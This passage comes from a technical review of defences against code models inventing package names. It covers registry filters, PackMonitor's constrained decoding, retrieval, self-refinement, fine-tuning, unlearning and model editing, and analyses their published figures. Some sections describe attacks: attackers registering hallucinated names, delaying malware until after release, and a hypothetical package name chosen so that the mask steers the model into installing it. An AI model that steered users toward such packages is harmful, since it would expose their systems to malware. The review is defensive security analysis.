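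Jiang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 13%, which is 72 false alarms divided by 543. That total seems to combine the 463 harmless packages with the 80 suspected attacks that the system caught. Among harmless packages alone, the rate is 16%. The 52% false-alarm rate from live use is probably too high, because analysts hadn't reviewed many of the packages that the table counts as harmless. Even so, it suggests that a check can do much worse in practice than on a research collection. In three months of use, analysts confirmed 301 threats, including 63 malware packages and 230 suspected attacks, while 37,266 more packages were waiting for review. One customer complained that its reputation was damaged when the system flagged a package as suspicious for having no README file.

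If used to filter invented names, ConfuGuard would miss some because it only examines names that resemble a popular one. Most invented names don't, although embeddings can find some of the more distant resemblances. One rule also treats a length difference of more than 30% as a sign that two names are unrelated. The malicious package unused-imports has a name half as long as eslint-plugin-unused-imports, so this rule would make ConfuGuard less likely to flag it.

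Another rule counts an update within the past 30 days as a sign of active maintenance, so a package that an attacker published yesterday would qualify. Hillah and colleagues, by contrast, treat a recent registration as a reason for suspicion.

A filter's result can also go out of date. Jiang and colleagues examined 240 attacks on npm and found that in 32 of them (13%), the attacker waited at least five days after the first release before adding malware. A filter that checks a package only when the model recommends it can therefore approve one that later becomes harmful.

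### A worked example

Suppose a model recommends 1,000 packages, 50 of them wrong, and half of the wrong names are registered. An existence check that handles import names and the standard library perfectly would remove the 25 unregistered names and reject no correct ones. That would leave 25 wrong names among 975, so the error rate would fall from 5% to 2.6%.

Now add a metadata check that catches a share $d$ of the remaining wrong names and rejects a share $f$ of the good ones. On average,

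$$\text{wrong names left} = 25(1-d), \qquad \text{good packages rejected} = 950f$$

The table applies ConfuGuard's rates, together with a hypothetical check that raises far fewer false alarms.

| Checks applied | Wrong names left | Good packages rejected | Share of accepted names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| existence check only | 25 | 0 | 2.6% |
| plus metadata: catches 87%, rejects 1% of good packages (hypothetical) | 3.3 | 9.5 | 0.3% |
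| plus metadata: catches 87%, rejects 16% (active attacks, research collection) | 3.3 | 152 | 0.4% |
| plus metadata: catches 59%, rejects 16% (suspected attacks, research collection) | 10.3 | 152 | 1.3% |
| plus metadata: catches 82%, rejects 52% (suspected attacks, live use) | 4.5 | 494 | 1.0% |

At a catch rate of 87%, the metadata check removes about 22 wrong names. If it also rejects more than 2.3% of good packages, most of the packages it rejects are good. ConfuGuard's false-alarm rates are too high to apply here, because they come from packages whose names already looked suspicious. Models often recommend popular packages such as numpy, whose names would rarely look suspicious. Whether the check is worth using depends on its false-alarm rate for the packages that models recommend, which nobody has measured.

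False alarms also add up when an answer imports several packages. The programs in Hillah's trial imported between 2.5 and 3 external packages on average. If a filter has an independent 16% chance of rejecting each of three good packages, the chance that it rejects at least one is $1-0.84^3$, or 41%. A pipeline like Raj and Sahu's would then send about two in five good answers back for another try.

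The assumption that half of the wrong names are registered favors the metadata check. If only 1% were registered, the existence check alone would leave one wrong name for every 2,000 recommendations. Even the hypothetical metadata check, with its 1% false-alarm rate, would then reject at least 19 good packages for each wrong one it stopped. That wrong package might be malicious, so a company with valuable systems could still want the check, though it would probably be better as a warning than as an automatic block.

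### Invented functions inside real packages

A filter can find invented functions and parameters through static analysis, which examines code without running it. Python programmers already check their own code with two free tools, Mypy and Pyright.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested these tools on programs written by six models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, for three sets of tasks. They defined hallucinations broadly, counting invented functions and parameters as well as missing packages. In one example, a model gave a real word-counting tool in scikit-learn an invented setting called punctuation_pattern. They also counted real packages that weren't installed on the test machine, such as numpy_indexed. Their percentages therefore don't measure how well a filter catches invented package names.

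The share of these hallucinations that Pyright caught ranged from 14% in GPT-3.5's answers to BigCodeBench to 85% in Claude 3's answers to DS-1000, a set of data science problems. But when the researchers examined 200 failures from each set by hand, they found that the tools had often flagged a program for something other than its hallucination.

| Tasks | Flagged by Mypy or Pyright | Flagged for the right reason | Within reach of static analysis |
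|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| ODEX | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |

The last column is the researchers' estimate of what such tools could catch if they were much better. Part of the gap comes from Python, which doesn't require programmers to declare the types of data a function accepts, so the tools rely on separate descriptions of each library, which are often incomplete. Other failures depend on the data, such as when filtering a table happens to remove every row. In ODEX and BigCodeBench, more than a third of the sampled failures came from ambiguous tasks.

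Pyright also flags working code. Only 34% of the programs it flagged among GPT-4's BigCodeBench answers contained an error of any kind, so a pipeline that retried every flagged program would mostly replace good answers.

To detect missing packages, static analysis tools check whether a module is installed on the user's machine. An attacker therefore can't make an invented name pass by registering it, as they could with a registry lookup. However, the tools also reject useful packages that the user hasn't installed yet.

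Miranda-Pena and colleagues also sent the failed programs to another model, o3-mini, for repair. For GPT-4's answers to DS-1000, repair with Pyright's report raised the share of programs that ran from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that solved the task only from 47.7% to 48.7%. Without a static analysis report, o3-mini did slightly better, at 85.3% and 49.3%. The contrast was greatest for Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, where repair without a report raised the share that ran from 47.2% to 77.9% and the share that solved the task from 5.9% to 9.7%. Some of the 42 answers that a retry or the bigger model rescued in Raj and Sahu's trial may also fail to solve the task, because they only had to name packages that the filter accepted.

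## Trials of blocking invalid names during generation

Constrained decoding prevents a model from writing an invalid package name, whereas a filter on finished answers acts only after the model has written one. PackMonitor, which Liu and colleagues published through the software testing conference ISSTA in 2026, applies constrained decoding to `pip install` commands. In tests on five small models, the share of recommended packages that didn't exist fell to zero. The tests didn't measure whether the packages recommended instead were the right ones.

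### How PackMonitor works

PackMonitor runs alongside the model and checks each token before the model commits to it:

1. A parser reads the answer as it grows and sorts it into prose, ordinary code and install commands. It does nothing until a line in a code block begins with `pip install`. From there to the end of the line, it expects package names.
2. An automaton tracks how much of a name the model has written. Liu and colleagues built it from the 706,618 names on PyPI at the time. Each state stands for the beginning of at least one listed name, such as "goo", and each new character leads to another state. Some states also mark the end of a complete name.
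3. A token trie connects tokens to characters. The automaton moves one character at a time, but a token such as "google" adds six. The trie is a tree of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary, with shared beginnings merged. By following the tree and the automaton together, the program finds every token that could still lead to a listed name.
4. A mask rules out all the other tokens. The model can write a space or a line break only where a complete name ends.

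Let $\ell(v)$ be the model's score for token $v$, and let $A(s)$ be the set of tokens that the automaton permits in state $s$. The mask changes the scores to

$$\ell'(v)=\begin{cases}\ell(v) & \text{if } v\in A(s)\\ -\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The usual conversion from scores to probabilities then gives

$$p'(v)=\frac{p(v)}{\sum_{u\in A(s)}p(u)} \quad \text{for } v\in A(s), \qquad p'(v)=0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

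Blocking invalid tokens scales up the probabilities of the permitted ones by the same factor so that they sum to one. Guided decoding methods such as DoLa, which Djire and colleagues tested, also adjust token probabilities, but they can't rule out a name because they don't check names against a list.

Building the automaton for 700,000 names takes 4.4 seconds, and loading a saved copy takes 0.08 seconds. Saving a copy is essential, because generation took 2.8 to 6.2 times as long when Liu and colleagues rebuilt the automaton for every answer. For three million names, building took 21 seconds and loading took 0.25 seconds. The npm registry is larger still, but loading time would probably not be the obstacle there.

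### A small example

Suppose the list contains only protobuf, google-auth and google-cloud-storage. A user wants a Python program that reads Protocol Buffers, so the right command is `pip install protobuf`, but the model tends to write google-protobuf. That is the name of the JavaScript version on npm, where Google's *Protocol Buffers* page gives the command `npm install google-protobuf`.

Suppose, with made-up probabilities, that the model begins the name with "google" 70% of the time and with "protobuf" 30% of the time. The mask permits both because the list has names that begin with each, including two that begin with google. After "google-", the model gives protobuf a probability of 95%, auth 4% and cloud 1%. No listed name begins with google-protobuf, so the mask removes protobuf. Rescaling the other two probabilities to total 100% raises auth to 80% and cloud to 20%. If the model picks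 cloud, it can only complete the name as google-cloud-storage.

The command therefore names google-auth in 56% of answers, google-cloud-storage in 14% and protobuf in 30%. The mask doesn't make the right package any more likely. Without the mask, most of the wrong answers would have ended in a failed install, but now they all install a package for something else. The full PyPI list would offer more google packages, but the model still couldn't go back and delete "google".

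The mask checks whether a token *can* lead to a listed name but does not account for how likely the model is to get there. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. Its rules allow 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. A model that assigns every string equal probability should write 00000 in one of every 17 answers. Under a mask it does so in half of them, because half the answers begin with 0 and can then only continue to 00000.

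*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that the size of this distortion depends on how much probability the model gave to valid continuations. In the example, the model gave them only 5% after "google-".

Özgü and colleagues correct the distortion by multiplying the probability of each permitted token by an estimate of the chance that it leads to a valid result. In the package example, perfect estimates would be 0.05 for "google" and 1 for "protobuf", and the model would then write protobuf in about 90% of answers. They trained a small model to make the estimates for logic formulas and database queries, where it added at most a quarter to the time masking took. Whether such estimates would be accurate for 700,000 package names is unknown.

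A plain mask works much better when the mistake comes at the end of a name. If the list contains python-dateutil and no name that extends it, a model about to write python-dateutils can't add the s, and the command is correct. But few invented names are that close to a real one, so this kind of repair is probably less common.

### Results on five models

Liu and colleagues tested PackMonitor with HFuzzer, a program by Zhao and colleagues that generates coding tasks and checks the answers for invented packages. HFuzzer used DeepSeek-V3 to write the tasks. Each model went through 1,000 rounds in each of five conditions: no defence, PackMonitor, retrieval, self-refinement, and retrieval and self-refinement together. The table gives the percentage of recommended names that were not on PyPI.

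| Model | No defence | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Both | PackMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 8.39 | 5.77 | 7.55 | 6.17 | 0 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 6.27 | 5.94 | 3.98 | 1.30 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.71 | 5.15 | 4.22 | 4.76 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.93 | 4.79 | 3.93 | 4.34 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.25 | 3.33 | 1.95 | 2.54 | 0 |

The alternatives helped only modestly, with one apparent exception. CodeLlama's rate fell to 1.30% with retrieval and self-refinement together, but the number of packages it recommended also fell, from 1,004 to 231. Small differences in the table are weak evidence. Qwen's slightly worse result with retrieval, for example, was 20 invented names out of 600, compared with 18 out of 553 without it. HFuzzer also adapts its tasks during testing, so the models didn't face identical tasks in each column.

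Unlike the other numbers, the zeros follow from the test's design. The same PyPI list determined which names the model could write and which names counted as invented, so a working mask would have scored zero even with harder prompts or a worse model. The test does show that the parser found the install commands and that the mask let no invented names through. The formal guarantee holds only if the model finishes the name, so an answer that hits its length limit partway through a name could still end in a fragment.

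It would be more useful to know how many names the mask changed, and how many of those changes were right. Liu and colleagues don't report this, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how many names changed. With PackMonitor, the five models recommended 7,155 packages. If they would otherwise have invented names at the same rates as before, the mask changed about 440 of these, or 6%. Some of those changes will be good repairs, like python-dateutil, and others will be wrong, like google-auth. The share of wrong packages among all recommendations could therefore have fallen a lot or hardly at all.

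With PackMonitor, the number of recommendations fell by 2% to 11% for four models but rose by half for CodeLlama, from 1,004 to 1,514. Liu and colleagues describe the number as comparable with and without PackMonitor, which is true of the four models but not of CodeLlama.

The different tasks may explain some of this, and the mask may explain the rest. In the grammar that Liu and colleagues published, only a space or a line break can follow a package name, and after a space the model must name another package. The grammar doesn't allow version numbers, as in `numpy==1.26`, or comments. A model that would normally have written one of these may have written a space instead and then listed unneeded packages. Reading CodeLlama's commands would be an easy way to check this guess.

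With PackMonitor, generation took 1.07 to 1.28 times as long as with no defence, compared with 1.10 to 1.70 times for retrieval and 1.05 to 1.94 times for self-refinement. The largest average delay was only 0.58 seconds, for CodeLlama, which went from 2.43 to 3.01 seconds, although the paper gives the worst case as about 0.2 seconds. The masking may account for only part of CodeLlama's delay, because the model was also writing more package names.

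The team ran HumanEval, the standard code-generation test, with and without PackMonitor to find out whether it makes models worse at programming. All five scores stayed the same, from 18.3% for CodeLlama to 79.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder. HumanEval tasks involve writing short Python functions and seldom need an install command, so the mask would hardly ever have switched on. The models also ran at temperature 0, where the same model normally gives the same answer to the same prompt. The identical scores are good evidence that the parser leaves ordinary code alone, but they don't show what happens when the mask does act, such as whether a program still runs after the mask has changed its install command.

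### Evidence from other kinds of lists

Researchers have measured how accuracy changes when a mask limits a model's output to a list of something other than library names, such as categories, codes or tools. The results depend on whether the model's answer without the mask is roughly right and only badly worded.

Xu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, tested six models on sorting four sets of questions into categories. In 21 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, accuracy was highest with a mask, which blocks invalid category names during generation. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, sorted 4.8% of banking questions correctly without a mask and 24.8% with one, mainly because only 6.6% of its unmasked answers were valid categories. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues more generally that masking the final answer usually improves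 it if the prompt, the format and the reasoning before the answer stay the same.

In these category tests, however, the lists had at most 150 entries, all shown in the prompt. Xu and Bouyarmane also tried the full list of 74,719 American medical diagnosis codes. Every masked answer was a valid code but none was correct, so a test of validity alone would have missed the failure. The model also scored 0% when it answered freely and a program matched its answer to the nearest code, so the mask did not cause the errors.

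Package recommendation falls between these cases. The list of package names is far too long for a prompt, but models have learned the popular packages well, and more than nine in ten of the names in Liu's trial were real even without a defence.

Sometimes a model should recommend no library, for example when Python's standard library is enough. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, studied a similar choice, in which a model must pick one of ten tools or answer "None" if no tool fits. With answers limited to one line, a mask raised the smallest model's accuracy in English from 16.5% to 43.0% when one of the tools fit. When none did, its accuracy fell from 59.0% to 35.5%, although the mask allowed "None". But in Korean, the same model correctly answered "None" more often with the mask, largely because many of its unmasked answers had been unreadable.

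PackMonitor gives the model less opportunity to avoid recommending a package than Lee's method does. Once the model writes `pip install`, the mask switches on and the line can't end until it contains a listed name, even if the command wasn't needed.

### Where the mask doesn't reach

Liu and colleagues tested only chat answers with `pip install` commands. They note that their results don't cover other places where package names can appear, such as requirements.txt files (which list packages for pip to install together), Dockerfiles and the configuration of automated builds. The results also don't cover coding agents that carry out a whole task. The method should work for other installers, such as npm or conda, with a suitable list and parser, but the team didn't try any. They also say that a valid name doesn't guarantee a working program, since the package may be the wrong version or lack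 the function that the code calls.

The parser doesn't restrict import statements or prose, so an answer can contradict itself. The model might explain that the program needs google-protobuf, write code that imports google.protobuf, and then give a command that installs google-auth. If a user runs the command, the installation succeeds, but the program then fails with an error that a module is missing. Without the mask, pip would have immediately reported that it couldn't find google-protobuf.

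The guarantee also depends on a complete and current list. Earlier versions of Churilov's study of hallucination rates used the lists that came with Spracklen's data and wrongly counted packages registered since then as invented, which inflated the rates. The same error in a mask would make a package impossible to recommend, even if the user had asked for it by name, and the model would write another name in its place. A company's private packages would also be blocked unless someone added them to the list. Liu and colleagues suggest refreshing the list regularly. This would add newly registered packages, including any registered by attackers.

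The greatest practical obstacle is lack of access to the model's token probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that services such as OpenAI's didn't expose them, so their users couldn't use the method.

Some services now do the masking themselves. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide describes a feature that restricts the model's output to a format the user supplies, including fields that accept only values from a fixed list. A programmer could ask for package names in such a field and build the install command from them. But the lists must be short. According to Xu and Bouyarmane, OpenAI allows 1,000 values and Google's Gemini fails at about 120. They took these limits from 2024 documentation, so the numbers may have changed. Lists of this size are enough for many companies' approved packages, but PyPI has hundreds of times as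 many names.

### Masking compared with a filter on the finished answer

A filter could instead check the finished answer against the same list of 706,618 names and have the model try again until every name passes. *Cross-Dialect Generalization Without Retraining* (2026), a study of code in a language that compilers use internally, proves that its masked decoder and a generate-then-check loop can produce the same set of outputs. The mask needs one attempt, while the loop needed 1.83 on average with a small model. For package names, both methods therefore guarantee that the names are registered, but neither detects whether an attacker registered them.

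The proof covers which outputs are possible but not how often each one occurs, and the methods can differ greatly in how often they produce each output. The next table uses the earlier example with three listed names. In the last column, the model restarts the name after each rejection, with the same probabilities each time.

| Name in the command | No defence | Mask | Retry until the name is on the list |
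|---|---|---|---|
| google-protobuf (not on the list) | 66.5% | 0% | 0% |
| protobuf (correct) | 30.0% | 30.0% | 89.6% |
| google-auth | 2.8% | 56.0% | 8.4% |
| google-cloud-storage | 0.7% | 14.0% | 2.1% |

The retries do better because they discard the whole name, including the "google" that led to the wrong name. They take three attempts on average. The advantage disappears if the model has no good alternative. Some invented names recur in every repeat, and for these a filter could retry for a long time without getting anything else. The mask always produces a listed name in one attempt, even when the model has almost no basis for choosing it.

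A filter that rejects an invalid name can still use that name to help the user. It can report that google-protobuf isn't on PyPI, point out that npm has a package by that name, or suggest protobuf because the code imports google.protobuf. PackMonitor instead puts google-auth in the command, which then looks correct. A second filter that checked PyPI for the name would approve it.

A mask could keep some of this information. The program has access to the model's original scores, so it could record whenever it blocks the most probable token and flag that command for the user to check. It could also stop there and let the model output a message that it has no suitable package to recommend. Either change would make the tool somewhat less convenient, because its answers would no longer always look finished.

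Masking may also allow an attack that retries don't. Suppose PyPI reserves the invented name google-protobuf so that nobody can register it, and an attacker registers google-protobuf-tools instead. If the mask uses the full registry as its list, the model can write google-protobuf, because a listed name begins that way, but it can't stop there, because google-protobuf itself isn't listed. If no other listed name begins the same way, the model has to continue to the attacker's package. Without a mask, the model would usually have stopped at google-protobuf, and the installation would have failed. This attack is hypothetical, and a curated list would prevent it.

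## Comparison experiments: retrieval, self-checking and retraining

PackMonitor's mask blocks invalid names but doesn't make the right package any more likely. Other methods try to make real names more likely by adding package information to the prompt, having the model check its own answer, or changing the model's weights. None guarantees a valid name, and some make the model worse at programming, but the best have cut the rate of invented names by more than 80%.

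### Three methods on two models

Spracklen and colleagues compared retrieval, self-refinement and fine-tuning on DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, one of the better open models in their main experiment, and CodeLlama 7B, one of the worst.

Retrieval worked like this:

1. Llama-2 read the descriptions of the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages and wrote five questions that each package could help to answer. Without duplicates, this gave 65,000 statements of the form "Package X could answer questions about Y".
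2. The team stored the statements in a vector database, which represents each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings end up close together.
3. For each new prompt, a program fetched the five closest statements and added them to the prompt. The model could use the packages they named or ignore them.

In self-refinement, the model listed its packages and then judged from memory whether they were valid. If it rejected one, it was told to avoid that name and wrote a new answer, for up to five rounds.

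Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. The team took the package lists from the main experiment, removed the invented names, and fine-tuned the models on the 560,000 samples that remained.

The table gives the share of recommended names that didn't exist.

| Model | No defence | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder | 16.14% | 12.24% | 13.04% | 2.66% | 2.40% |
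| CodeLlama | 26.28% | 13.40% | 25.51% | 10.27% | 9.32% |

Fine-tuning did best by a wide margin, and adding retrieval and self-checking to it improved the result by less than a percentage point. The fine-tuned DeepSeek model invented names less often than any of the GPT models in the main experiment.

But retraining lowered DeepSeek's score on HumanEval, the standard programming test, from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. Spracklen and colleagues point out that 25.3% is still close to Mistral 7B's score, but DeepSeek's score roughly halved, which matters to anyone who chose it for programming. One likely cause is that the training examples all ended in a list of packages, so the models were trained to write lists rather than programs.

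Liu and colleagues later tried the same fine-tuned models and found them noticeably worse at following instructions. The models broke HFuzzer's required output format so often that the team had to go back to Spracklen's prompts. The hallucination rates the team then reported match the original ones to two decimal places, so they are probably the earlier results repeated and shouldn't count as a replication.

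The fine-tuning result may also overstate the benefit. The training examples came from the main experiment's prompts, so the models may have been trained on the test questions. Retrieval had a smaller advantage of this kind, because Llama-2 had written half of the prompts from descriptions of popular packages, and most of those packages were presumably in the database too.

### Why self-refinement depends on the model

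Self-refinement can only help if the model can recognise package names it has invented. Spracklen's team tested this separately by asking four models "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" about a mixture of real and invented names. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek Coder correctly judged more than 75% of the names from their own answers. CodeLlama called most names valid, which explains why self-refinement barely changed its hallucination rate.

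A model can reject a name it has just written because it can now judge the whole name. While writing, it commits to one token at a time, and a plausible opening can lead to a name that matches no real library. The models also recognized other models' invented names about as well as their own, so they don't seem to need special insight into their own mistakes.

A model that judges package names with 80% accuracy can reject more real names than invented ones, because most names are real. Suppose it recommends 100 packages, 16 of them invented, and judges 80% of each kind correctly. It will reject about 13 invented names and 17 real ones. If a program deleted every rejected name, about 3 of the remaining 70 would be invented, or 4.5%. DeepSeek's rate under self-refinement was 13.04%, so most of the potential gain seems to have been lost when the model wrote its new answers. Many invented names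 recur every time the model is asked, and a replacement can be invented too.

Later results vary just as much. *Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* tested self-refinement on prompts that usually lead to invented names. The hallucination rate fell from 40.9% to 22.6% for DeepSeek Coder and from 49.9% to 26.7% for Qwen3 8B, but only from 43.1% to 39.0% for Llama 3.1 8B. When Djire and colleagues gave the same Llama model more ordinary tasks, self-refinement cut its Python rate from 24.5% to 10.8% and was the best defence for that model in all four languages. How well self-refinement works therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model, and results on easy tasks may not carry over to those where users most need help.

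### Seven defences on eight small models

Djire and colleagues compared retrieval and self-refinement with five forms of guided decoding, which changes how the software picks each token:

- **Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable token.
- **Contrastive decoding** compares the model with a weaker one. It favours tokens that the stronger model rates much higher than the weaker one does, roughly those with the largest $\log p_{\text{strong}}-\log p_{\text{weak}}$.
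- **DoLa** makes a similar comparison inside a single model, between its final layer and an earlier one. The idea is that later layers hold more factual knowledge.
- **Active layer-contrastive decoding (ALCD)** applies DoLa's comparison only at some steps, in this study those where the model's probabilities were spread over many tokens.
- **Nudging** brings in a second model to supply the next words whenever the first gives no token a probability of at least 40%.

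None of these methods uses a list of packages. They were designed to make ordinary prose more factual or helpful, and Djire's team wanted to know whether they would also work for package names.

The next table shows the average hallucination rates, in percent, from Djire's detailed results, with every model weighted equally. The default is ordinary sampling at temperature 1. The last column excludes the two DeepSeek models.

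| Method | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust | All | All without DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 22.2 | 23.4 | 35.1 | 38.2 | 29.7 | 29.3 |
| Retrieval | 11.5 | 36.1 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 18.1 | 17.3 |
| Self-refinement | 19.0 | 18.1 | 31.9 | 33.4 | 25.6 | 23.4 |
| Greedy | 19.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 | 34.7 | 25.6 | 21.7 |
| Nudging | 18.9 | 18.5 | 33.0 | 35.7 | 26.5 | 17.1 |
| Contrastive | 24.4 | 24.8 | 33.5 | 36.5 | 29.8 | 23.7 |
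| ALCD | 27.6 | 29.3 | 39.3 | 39.0 | 33.8 | 25.2 |
| DoLa | 32.3 | 35.0 | 46.5 | 38.1 | 38.0 | 23.1 |

Retrieval had the lowest average error rate overall and was the best method in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language. In Ruby and Rust it removed about two thirds of the errors. In JavaScript, however, it raised the error rate for seven of the eight models, and the average across all eight rose by 12.7 percentage points. Gemma 1B's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%.

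This is strange, because a name copied from an accurate index of npm packages should always count as real. Djire and colleagues suspect the index or their search setup. A program may have dropped the first part of two-part npm names such as @babel/core, making real packages look missing, but this is only a guess. Until someone finds the cause, the JavaScript result is better evidence that retrieval can fail unnoticed than that it doesn't suit JavaScript.

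Contrastive decoding, ALCD and DoLa didn't lower the overall average, mostly because of the two DeepSeek models. Under DoLa, between 83.5% and 91.2% of the smaller one's names were invented. For the other six models, every method in the table beat the default on average, and nudging did as well as retrieval. The team used the same settings for all the models when testing each method, so the DeepSeek results may reflect unsuitable settings.

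Nudging succeeded, but a small model may have improved mainly by borrowing words from a bigger one, since the settings list the largest model in the family as the helper. Someone with enough memory to run both could just use the bigger one. Nudging also made the models recommend much less, with 17,628 names in Python compared with 79,965 by default.

For Llama 8B and DeepSeek 6.7B, the rates under greedy decoding and default sampling are identical to one decimal place in all four languages. Default sampling involves chance and greedy decoding doesn't, so eight matches are very unlikely. One set of figures may have ended up in both columns by mistake. If so, greedy decoding's true average could be higher or lower than 25.6%.

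All these figures come from a task in which the models only listed packages. When Djire's team asked for complete programs, self-refinement increased the number of invented packages as well as real ones. Guided decoding often damaged the code. With nudging, 29% of DeepSeek 6.7B's Rust programs contained syntax errors, whereas the default and greedy settings produced almost none for most models. The team didn't try retrieval on this task.

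### When retrieval helps

Retrieval removed about two thirds of the invented names in Djire's Ruby and Rust tests and about half in Spracklen's test of CodeLlama, but Liu's team found only small gains from it. Differences in the tasks probably explain much of this gap. Each of Djire's tasks came from one package's description, so the search had a good chance of finding that package. Liu's team used HFuzzer, which makes tasks by combining random phrases, so there may be no single package that fits. A programmer's real question could resemble either kind of task.

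The type of output also matters. In Djire's and Spracklen's tests, the model answered with a list of packages, so it could copy names from the prompt. Liu's models first wrote a program and then the commands to install its packages, so the program had already largely determined which packages to name.

Zheng and colleagues also looked at names in programs. They searched the 10,000 most downloaded Rust crates for the five most relevant to each task, and added a list of standard-library modules that models often mistake for crates. Retrieval lowered the rate from 21.9% to 20.0% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and from 19.3% to 18.3% for OpenCoder, and raised it slightly for Qwen2.5-Coder. Self-refinement lowered the rate for all three models by 2 to 3 percentage points.

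Those Rust figures probably understate how well both methods work. The study's way of extracting names seems to have counted a lot of correct code as invented crates, and neither method could reduce those false errors. If half of the 20% was miscounting, a drop of 3 points would be nearly a third of the real errors.

### Prompts that contain a fake name

Djire and colleagues also compared the defences on their prompts asking for a nonexistent package. Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Retrieval tended to suit the weaker models and self-refinement the stronger ones.

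The average rate was 73% without a defence and still about 60% with either retrieval or self-refinement. Retrieval halved the average in Python but was much less effective in Ruby, and it slightly raised the average in Rust.

Guided decoding was unreliable here, most likely because a name in the prompt makes the same name more probable in the answer, and methods that only compare probabilities use no information that could count against it. Retrieval at least puts five real packages beside the fake name, but they don't show that the requested package doesn't exist, since any search returns only a few of the packages that do. A plain registry lookup would have caught the Python and JavaScript names, because none of them was registered.

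### Adaptive unlearning

Two studies from 2026 change a model's weights more selectively than ordinary fine-tuning. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, describe a method called adaptive unlearning. Machine unlearning usually removes something specific from a model, such as a private document. Nobody can list all the package names a model might invent, so this method has to find them as it goes:

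1. The model answers a set of coding prompts several times and names the packages it would use.
2. A program looks up each name in a saved copy of PyPI's list.
3. Training makes the real names more probable and the invented ones less probable, and holds the rest of the text close to what it was.
4. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five cycles, the model rewords it and the process starts again with the new wording.

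The training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, each of which applies to different tokens in the same answer:

$$L = 1.00\,L_{\text{real names}} + 1.25\,L_{\text{invented names}} + 1.00\,L_{\text{other text}}$$

The loss for invented names depends on how probable a name is now compared with its probability under the original model. It lowers the probability strongly at first, then more weakly as the name becomes rare. Lowering the probability without limit can make a model produce gibberish. The loss for other text was also essential. In an early version without it, the model got much worse at programming and sometimes kept writing without stopping.

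The team started from 20 prompts chosen because they produced many invented names. The rate of invented names fell from 21.23% to 2.56% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.75% to 6.13% for one with 16 billion.

The smaller model's average score on four programming tests rose from 67.0% to 68.6%. The larger model's average fell from 77.4% to 73.2%, and its HumanEval score fell by 8 points. The larger model uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters per token, and Spracklen and colleagues suggest that this made the training harder to target, though they didn't test this. Gradient ascent, an older and simpler form of unlearning, left the larger model's programming almost unchanged but cut its hallucination rate only to 13.75%.

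The method, which the title calls "surgical", changed the smaller model's code far less than it changed the package recommendations. It changed the model's answers to general instructions about 70% as much as the recommendations, by the team's own measure of how far the probabilities had moved. The programming tests wouldn't show whether the answers to general instructions had got worse.

Both parts of the training on names were necessary for the smaller model. Reinforcing the real names alone left the rate at 12.1%, and suppressing the invented ones alone left it at 12.4%. In one example, the model recommended the invented packages wsgi and asgi for a web framework. Training replaced them with uvicorn, a real web server, and wsgiref, which comes with Python and doesn't need to be installed. The lookup counted wsgiref as correct because the name is in the registry, so the training made a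 mismatched name more likely.

The claim that the method works on unseen prompts is based on 40 new prompts that ChatGPT wrote as variants of the 20 training prompts, two for each. The model had also trained on its own rewordings of the same 20 tasks. The test therefore shows only that the effect survives a change of wording, not that it extends to other tasks. This result is still useful, because training on the original wording alone left the rate above 10%.

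### Model editing

*Mitigating Package Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Model Editing* provides a better test of new tasks. Its method, BOUND, changes only a few parts of the model. For each training prompt, it has a set $G$ of real names and a set $H$ of invented ones from the model's earlier answers. It then computes a risk score from the model's scores $z$ for the tokens in those names:

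$$R = \mathrm{LSE}(z[H]) - \lambda\,\mathrm{LSE}(z[G])$$

LSE is a smooth version of the maximum, so $R$ is high when the model favours an invented name over the real ones. $\lambda$ sets how much the real names count. BOUND finds the five weight matrices in the model that affect $R$ most and attaches a small trainable correction to each, leaving the matrices themselves unchanged. Like adaptive unlearning, the training encourages real names, discourages invented ones and is meant to keep other behaviour the same. The corrections take up 731 kilobytes on average, compared with 14 gigabytes for a fully fine-tuned model. Finding the matrices and training the corrections took less than two minutes.

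The researchers tested DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on prompts for which more than half of a model's answers contained an invented name. They trained on 50 such prompts at a time and kept hundreds of others for testing. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Test | Invented names before | Invented names after |
|---|---|---|
| Package lists, training prompts | 44.6% | 9.0% |
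| Package lists, new prompts | 44.2% | 15.3% |
| `pip install` commands, new prompts | 33.4% | 22.0% |
| Complete programs, new prompts | 26.2% | 22.8% |

The edit worked on new prompts, but it had less effect the more the task differed from the lists used in training. In complete programs it removed only about one in eight of the invented names. Most HumanEval scores changed by less than two points. The study didn't test the models on ordinary prompts, where they invent fewer names even without the edit, so the benefit to an average user is unknown.

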